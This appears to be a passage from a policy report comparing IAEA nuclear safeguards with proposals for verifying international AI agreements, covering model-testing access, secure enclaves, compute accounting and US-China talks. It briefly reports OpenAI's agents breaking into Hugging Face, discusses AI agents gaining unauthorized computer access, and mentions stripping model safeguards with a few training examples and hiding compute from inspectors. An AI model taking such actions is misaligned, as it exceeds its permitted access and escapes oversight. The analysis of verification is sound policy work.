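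A country under a comprehensive safeguards agreement must first declare to the IAEA all its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that handle it. In June 2025, 191 countries had some kind of safeguards agreement in force (IAEA, 2025).

Inspectors also use material accounting, which resembles a bank audit. A plant that begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 109 kg, someone may have taken a kilogram, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Small percentage errors matter more in a large plant. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen any.

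Inspectors then visit to check the records against the material on site. They count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, but the standard agreement under the treaty confines most routine inspections to agreed points within declared facilities. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

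The agency judges how much missing material would matter using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for waste in manufacturing, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and such deadlines determine how often and how intensively it needs to inspect (IAEA, 2026).

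Iran's stockpile shows how the calculation works. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing that by 25 kg gives 10.6, which is why news reports describe the stockpile as enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

A country can also accept an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. It must then report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of secret work. The EU regards a comprehensive agreement together with an Additional Protocol as the current standard for verification, but countries may refuse the Protocol.

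That choice limits what the IAEA can conclude. For 2024, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 31 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, according to Energy Jobline (2025). It reached the same limited conclusion for another 61 countries because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. It could draw no conclusion for three treaty members that had not brought their agreements into force. The agency publishes these differences, so other governments know where its assurance is weak.

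If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to correct the breach and, under the Statute, "shall report" it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, which require nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

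### Inspecting by the kilogram

The standard agreement uses a formula to limit routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is 30 × √E, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. The maximum is never less than 450. A plant with 400 kg could receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with 2,500 kg up to 1,500. A reactor adds 50 inspector-days to its country's total.

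This formula does not depend on whether anyone trusts the government that owns the plant. A powerful member could not get a rival inspected more often merely by voicing suspicions, or get an ally with a lot of plutonium inspected less often. The US centre's public evaluations of Chinese models did not follow a neutral rule like this.

The drawback was that inspectors spent much of their time in countries few people suspected. During the 1980s, Canada, Japan and West Germany took up a large part of the agency's effort because they had big civilian nuclear industries. Iraq had declared very little nuclear material. Inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some on the same site. Inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the program only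 after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The earlier inspectors had correctly reported that the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was. An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way if it tested only the models that companies declared. A developer could then pass every test while using a more dangerous, undeclared model in its own laboratory.

The IAEA could have caught Iraq more easily if it had considered which countries were suspected of cheating as well as how much nuclear material they had. Suppose country A has 90% of the world's nuclear material and a 0.1% chance of cheating, while country B has 10% and a 5% chance. An agency that allocates 1,000 inspector-days according to quantity alone sends 900 to A. If it weights each country's share of the material by its chance of cheating, it sends about 850 to B. In practice, someone would have to estimate B's chance of cheating, and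 if B's enemies supply the estimate, they also decide where most of the inspectors go.

Since the 1990s, the IAEA has moved toward judging each country as a whole, which allows it to inspect less where it has good reason for confidence. Russia objected that this approach gave officials too much discretion and could let political judgments and foreign intelligence influence inspections. Although the objection served Russia's interests, it was a fair description of the risk.

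### Where national interests enter

The largest concession to national interest is in the treaty itself. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a bomb before 1967. They don't have to accept inspections, although each has offered some civilian facilities for them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the IAEA checks only particular items there. The agency therefore inspects most thoroughly in countries that don't have nuclear weapons.

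An AI treaty that followed the same pattern would exempt the countries that already had frontier developers. Inspectors could visit Kenya and Norway but would need an invitation to examine OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption. It took effect in 1997 and required both the United States and Russia to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States also passed a law that lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. In 2018, months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, Britain accused Russia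 of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. So great powers will sometimes accept the same rules as everyone else, but it probably helped that their armed forces had little use left for chemical weapons, whereas frontier AI is becoming more useful to them.

National interests also affect who runs the IAEA. The outgoing Board gives 13 of the Board's 35 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. All the member countries elect the other 22. During the 1956 negotiations over the Statute, Burma warned of a "monopoly", and India said that a few industrial countries might create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age. In 1969 an American delegate acknowledged that 11 members were effectively permanent.

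The seats for advanced countries sometimes went to the wrong ones. South Africa sat on the first Board as the most advanced country in Africa and the Middle East, and it later built six nuclear weapons in secret. Other African countries struggled to win seats. Mayhew describes how Morocco lost an election in 1957 despite an informal understanding among the negotiators that a second seat would go to its region. In 1962 the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend as observers without a vote. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but the change still hasn't taken effect 27 years later. One condition is that 90% of those voting approve a list that assigns every member to a region.

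One big advantage of the Board over the Security Council is that no country has a veto. A simple majority can find a country in breach, so the United States or China would need allies to block such a finding. In an AI body, majority voting would serve much the same purpose as the OECD's "consensus minus one" rule.

The IAEA also depends on its members for intelligence. It can buy satellite pictures, but it has no spies. American satellite photographs helped persuade the Board to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. The Statute lets each member decide what information would be helpful to share. A government has good reason to report a rival's secret laboratory but little reason to report its own or an ally's, and the agency can't examine information that nobody gives it. It can reject bad information that it does receive. In 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion of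 Iraq, it told the Security Council that documents supplied by the United States, which described an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger, were not authentic.

Funding also gives members influence, although less directly. They pay on a scale based on the UN's, so rich countries pay most. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that its safeguards department also relies on governments and other partners to develop and maintain its inspection methods. A donor that pays for better equipment can choose which problem to solve.

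### North Korea and Iran

The IAEA did better at detection in North Korea than it had in Iraq. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

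North Korea froze its plutonium program the next year under a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed. The country expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors later returned, then left again in April 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists remaining ready to go back "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

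The agency spent years asking Iran about traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, including three enrichment plants. An agreement that September allowed them back into many undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). In February 2026, the month another war broke out, the agency stopped its inspections on the ground. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant.

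ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board put off reporting the breach three times, despite the words "shall report" in the Statute. The Board voted to report it to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, about 15 months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the Council is unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

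By mid-November the agency had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect a diversion within one month. It believes that more than 200 kg of the most highly enriched material remains at one site, but it doesn't know how much of the rest survived. It told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

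Iran calls the September resolution a "political tool". It has a point about the sponsors, since one of them had bombed the sites the inspectors now want to see. But the traces of uranium were there before the war, and Iran had failed for years to explain them. National interests affected what other countries did with the finding more than they affected the finding itself. The bombing may also make inspection harder elsewhere, because a government that fears an attack has less reason to disclose where its nuclear facilities are.

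### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used them. Guterres welcomed the idea of such an agency the next month. Belfield lists academics, governments and the Pope among other early supporters, but notes that nobody put forward a substantial plan at the time. His International AI Agency was an attempt to supply one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argued for a body that would perform a similar role without copying the IAEA exactly. Gomes wants it to make downloadable models safer through controls built into chips, partly because many poorer countries can't train their own. Støre revived the comparison with the IAEA later that year, in September.

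Critics object that software is nothing like uranium. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that checking compliance with an AI ban was "practically impossible". He said the most advanced work may be secret, and the technology has a huge number of users who can build it into many other systems.

Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, so inspectors could monitor the training much as they monitor an enrichment plant. This is a good answer for the next frontier model but a poor one for a model that people can already download, because copying it takes no special equipment and altering it takes very little. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Belfield also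 accepts that his plan would make much less sense if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites.

A second objection is that the leading powers agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield expects evaluations to narrow the disagreement by replacing speculation with evidence. The events of 2026 only partly support him. UK AISI's tests of Mythos gave governments something definite to discuss, but people who had seen the same reports about Hugging Face still disagreed over whether the cause was dangerous technology or bad management. Agreement about the danger was also not enough to secure nuclear controls in 1946. Nobody doubted that atomic bombs were dangerous, but the Baruch Plan failed because each side feared the other more than it feared the bombs.

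Others say the IAEA is a bad model because it has failed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the agency missed Iraq's program and couldn't stop North Korea's. Belfield answers that most assessments consider it remarkably successful. The best evidence for his view is that North Korea is the only country to have built nuclear weapons after joining the treaty as a state without them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Inspections don't fully explain this record, since many countries relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb. But they gave neighbors such as Brazil and Argentina a way to reassure each other, which is valuable even if it doesn't stop a determined cheat.

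### Nuclear material and AI compared

| Feature | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and computing power |
| Danger threshold | 8 kg of plutonium | None that governments have agreed on |
| Cost of making more | High for every kilogram | Almost nothing to copy a finished model |
| Turning a civilian product to harmful use | Usually takes a specialized plant | Can take a few training examples (Gomes) |
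| Suppliers of key equipment | 6 to 59 companies for each controlled item (Belfield) | 1 to 3 companies at many steps (Belfield) |
| Physical traces | Particles that can last for decades | Heavy power use during training, but few traces of a copied model |
| Main owners | Governments and closely regulated utilities | Private companies |

The row on suppliers is the only one where AI looks easier to control than nuclear material. That advantage is important, because a government that wants to build frontier models in secret must first get the chips from somewhere, but it is incomplete. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months.

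The comparison is weakest when it comes to setting a threshold. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has barely changed in decades, so the IAEA can keep using the same figure, but the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps changing. According to Stanford University figures that Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 in under two years. Training costs have not fallen as much, but a fixed limit on computing power would still allow more capable models through every year.

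The IAEA has to establish how much plutonium there is and where, but not how dangerous it is. An exact copy of the agency for AI would count chips and check declarations about data centers. It could also verify a limit on training if states had agreed to one. But it would not do what most people mean by testing AI, such as running a simulated cyberattack. Somebody else would still have to choose whether to test for cyberattack, discrimination or loss of control, because measuring quantities doesn't help with that choice.

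The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China has about 15%, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites. An agency that divided its time in proportion to computing power would at least focus on the right countries, spending about 90% of its time in these two. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the opposite effect because it exempts the countries with the most weapons from mandatory inspections. An AI agency could avoid that mistake only if the United States and China agreed to let it in.

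## Whether outsiders can test a model without exposing its secrets

Before letting inspectors in, the United States and China would each want to know what secrets they could learn, which depends on what they are there to check. Inspectors testing a model that a developer has handed over need close access to what may be the company's most valuable asset. To check that nobody is hiding another model, they need to see chips, data centers and electricity records, but they may never need to use a model.

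*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, distinguishes between checking the computing that a developer declares against its records and finding the computing that it doesn't declare. An international body would have to do both, or it could miss a secret program, as the nuclear inspectors did in Iraq.

### How close a tester can get

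With black-box access, testers can prove that a model can complete a dangerous task by getting it to do so. If the model fails, they learn much less, because a different question might have worked. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that questioning is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors. The company risks little, since testers see roughly what a customer would see. The testers may risk more, because their questions end up on the company's servers.

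Companies can also give testers a version of the model without safeguards, as they have often done for the US centre. But a dishonest tester could use that version to carry out a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around the public version's safeguards.

Testers get better evidence if they can see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who ask 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Testers who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Testers may also be able to train the model a little further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. With full access, they can search the model's internal calculations for signs of deception.

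This access is riskier for the company. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from its token probabilities. Someone with full access might reconstruct the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Testers get the closest access when they work inside the company, where they can read training records, source code and the results of internal tests. They could then check whether the company's published report had left out its worst results. OpenAI once gave METR much less, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which reassures only people who already trust OpenAI. Inside access is risky for companies because testers remember what they see and may carry ideas from one developer to another.

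*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, because governments have more to lose if a data center also serves their armed forces.

Most outside testers get far less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to models' inner workings, source code and internal test results as "highly limited". Testers also get little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can't do much to design new ones. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test an old version.

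Some models can be tested without the deepest access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that asking the model questions and reading its answers might be enough for a minor update, while full access might suit a model with a sudden jump in ability. An international body could write such a rule into its standards, so that companies would know in advance when it would ask for their most valuable secrets.

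### Keeping both sides' secrets

The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers and have testers work on the developer's premises or connect through a controlled interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets testers run any analysis but prevents them from copying the weights. Companies can also escort visitors around the building, log every file they open and give them accounts that expire, as other industries routinely do.

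Some companies already give a foreign government's staff fairly close access to their work. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's specialists work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their model safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the same institute. These arrangements are voluntary, involve parties on friendly terms, and mostly protect the developer. Testers who run secret questions on the developer's computers still have to trust the developer not to read them.

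Secure computing is meant to keep both the developer's model and the testers' questions secret. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner can't look into. Before a test, the developer and the testers both approve the program that will run. The chip then produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. The developer sends in the model and the testers send in their questions, both encrypted, and only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out.

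OpenMined, which makes software for testing models without exposing their secrets, has taken part in at least two trials. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small one with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, so none of Anthropic's secrets were at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a more demanding trial with Google, in which the testers used unpublished questions from MLCommons and Singapore's institute. That is real progress, although the claim that it was the first comes from OpenMined itself. NIST is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

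A fixed list of questions is fairly easy to seal. A test like The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would be harder to seal because testers may want to adjust their methods during the test and read long records of what the model did. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could handle such tests, but both sides would have to agree on what code to allow and what the testers could see. A lower-tech alternative is a data center that both sides guard and trust.

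The chips may not be secure enough either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's older enclaves. OpenMined's trial with UK AISI used NVIDIA's H100, whose enclave could not cover work spread over several chips, though NVIDIA planned to add this in a later generation. Scher and Thiergart say the H100's enclave was also not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. A company worried about a competitor might accept that risk, but a government worried about a foreign intelligence service probably would not.

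Testers also have to know that they are testing the right model. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights and code, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprints taken at testing and at release match, the model is the same. But developers often change the model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless improvement would break the match. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of each change, which might show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

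Sealed tests could also make classified testing more believable abroad. The United States could prove to China that a particular model had received a particular score on a particular set of secret questions. But someone both governments trust would still have to read the questions and judge their quality.

### Counting what a training run uses

The best-developed way to look for hidden models is to look for the computing power that produces them.

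This example uses a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Illinois's frontier AI rules begin to apply, and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A developer that wanted to finish the run in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, would need about 29,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draw about 10 megawatts, so the run would need about 29 megawatts continuously.

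Large data centers are hard to overlook because satellites can pick them out by their cooling equipment. In one small study, a program that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but none below. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, although it probably misses some.

Electricity use alone can't show what a building is for. US officials have identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, and paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Inspectors would have to combine power records with other evidence.

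Inspectors could also track chips from the factories where they are made. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data center, then count a random sample there and install cameras to check that nobody moves the rest. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

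The difficulty is with the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they would be enough for more than 30 such training runs at once. They are probably scattered among many owners, but nobody can be sure.

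Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a log, and inspectors re-run samples of the logged work to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed. A data center with 50,000 chips has 120 million chip-hours available over 100 days. If inspectors confirm 80 million, the remaining 40 million are too few for the 69-million-hour run.

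This calculation is somewhat imprecise because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. According to Scher and Thiergart, a run that officially took 10²⁵ operations might have used 50% more, and an operator could exploit the difference.

### Why the count gets harder

If better algorithms cut the computing power developers need by a factor of ten, they would need 2,900 chips instead of 29,000, and about three megawatts instead of 29. The smaller run would fall below a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have many more places to inspect. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts.

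Smaller models cause a similar problem because, as Gomes points out, some run on ordinary computers that no inspector would visit. A developer can also improve a finished model with a little extra training or by letting it use more computing power on each answer, and a count of the computing power used in the original training run will miss both.

Developers can also split a training run across data centers. In the accounting example, the data center's 40 million unexplained chip-hours were too few for the run, but three such data centers would have 120 million. This was once a weak objection because training usually requires very fast connections between chips. According to Ansari, however, start-ups have now trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards.

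Scher and Thiergart would limit how much data can flow between groups of about 128 chips. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions, but data would move between them too slowly to train a large model together. They think this could be done within a year using existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful and considers limits built into the chips speculative, but thinks limits on outside connections are closer to being practical.

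The count is even less reliable when someone is deliberately hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most data centers with 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. If somebody is, inspectors can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run in the example. A count of chips and power can therefore give good assurance about companies that aren't trying to cheat, but much less about a determined government. These estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

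### What is ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to develop. Ansari rated similar methods in April 2026, using "near-term" for those that need engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centers and counting chips | Under 1 year | Ready now |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Near-term |
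| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years | Near-term in software, research needed for tamper-resistant versions |
| Re-running samples of training work | 1–5 years | Research needed |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | 2–5 years | Research needed |
| Proving that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Research needed on secure enclaves |

The two assessments agree fairly well, and they suggest a trade-off between using methods that are ready now and protecting developers' secrets. The ready methods involve people walking through data centers. If governments needed more certainty today, inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which requires no new technology but exposes some of the developer's most sensitive work. The methods designed to protect such secrets still need research.

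That research could take years to have any effect. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more companies and countries, which would make the chips harder to track.

Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data moving in and out of a group of chips, so inspectors could later check it against the operator's claims. The gateway is only a schematic design so far, and it would not help find undeclared chips.

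Staff may be the best source of information about secret projects. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready than any of the chip-based methods, because they need no new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work. A project that needed thousands of engineers would be much harder to keep secret than one with a few loyal employees, which might never produce a whistleblower.

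### What a pilot would have to show

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for specialists to attack the proposed systems. A useful pilot would include the kinds of cheating the methods are supposed to catch.

To check a sealed test, two institutes could run it on the same closed model, and one of them could then examine that model with full access. If full access revealed dangerous abilities that the sealed test had missed, governments would know what they were giving up in return for secrecy. The developer could also secretly substitute a slightly different model in some trials to see whether the test detects the change. This would take many trials, because a method that caught all 30 substitutions might still miss nearly one in ten. Attackers working for each side should also spend months trying to steal the model and the questions.

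To check the accounting, a data center could mix ordinary work with scaled-down versions of a forbidden training run, while inspectors tried to tell them apart. When operators cooperated, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test of how it performs when operators try to fool it. He also found no published rate of false alarms for methods based on power use. That rate matters because if inspectors wrongly accused 2% of 1,000 data centers each month, they would make 20 false accusations, and governments would soon stop taking the inspectors seriously.

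The search for hidden data centers needs its own trial. A government could withhold the locations of several data centers of different sizes and see which ones foreign inspectors found. This would show whether detection starts to fail at 10 megawatts, a figure that rests on a single open study. Governments would probably want to keep some of the results secret, because a list of the data centers that inspectors missed would help anyone planning to hide one.

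## Whether the leading AI powers would accept such a body

Foreign inspectors could look for hidden data centers in the United States and China only if both governments let them in, and neither has offered to. Both say people must stay in control of AI, and since September they have been discussing its risks with each other. They disagree about how much say other countries should have.

### What the United States refuses

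On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit (APEC) in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (SI), according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News the same day that he and Xi Jinping both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. At a press conference the next day, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

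These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules that many other countries would help write. In February his government was one of only two to vote against appointing the members of the UN Panel, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. He also prefers promises to laws at home, as the White House Accord shows. Even after agreeing on an alert system with Xi in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States would therefore probably refuse to join a body in which it had one vote among many, but it might accept a bilateral arrangement with China.

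That position could change before a treaty was ready. Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats will control Congress from January. One Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". Most of her colleagues may not go that far, and Trump could veto what they passed. Even a president who wanted to join a world body by treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so the United States might still not join after Trump leaves office.

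### What China asks for

China is much friendlier to international governance in principle. When a reporter asked in September whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted a "fair and equitable" system with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

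China has also proposed its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would help countries develop AI together, spread the benefits to poorer ones, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. They planned to work out the details with governments that wanted to join. Of the five functions an international body might perform, the plan clearly included only setting standards. Nothing in it suggested that the organization would test Chinese models or inspect Chinese data centers.

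The proposal appeals to countries that current testing neglects. A government with no frontier company and no institute may care more about getting computing power and trained staff than about whether a model can take over a corporate network. China made a similar appeal when it asked the UN Panel to treat countries' ability to use and govern AI as a core issue.

The UN also suits China for self-interested reasons. China can expect support in the General Assembly from many of the countries it offers to help, and it can veto any penalty in the Security Council. Praising the UN does not commit China to letting anyone examine an unreleased model from DeepSeek, so its support for a world body remains untested.

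### The governments that did not sign

Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the September statement. Trump's dislike of global rules is enough to explain the American absence. China's absence is more puzzling, since China wants the UN in charge and the statement asked UN members to explore a new institution. Beijing may have found it harder to accept the statement's call for mandatory testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.

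The same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of UK AISI, could make it an "honest broker". Signing a text that Washington and Beijing had not accepted might have made that role harder, although this is an inference and Burnham did not say so.

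It is harder to guess why France, Japan and India stayed out. All three belong to the G20, so Burnham will need their agreement too.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, each government published a short text about further talks, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits and set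 up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

The next exchange was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 4 December, it was still unclear whether the exchange had taken place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side put that agreement into a written statement. China's account of the meeting reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

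Bessent's remarks of 10 November are more relevant to an international body. He said he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could do that without showing each other a model or a classified test question. They could begin by running the same tests on a downloadable model.

The incident channel is less developed than its announcement suggests. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorized access to computers in either country. For the channel to work, each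 government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If OpenAI's agents had instead attacked a Chinese company between 11 and 13 July, Washington could not have told Beijing until 20 July what had happened, because OpenAI didn't know before then. If OpenAI had then taken the full 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for reporting, the warning would have reached Beijing ten days after the attack ended. Chinese officials would meanwhile have had to decide whether the US government was behind the attack.

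### The Manchester Compact

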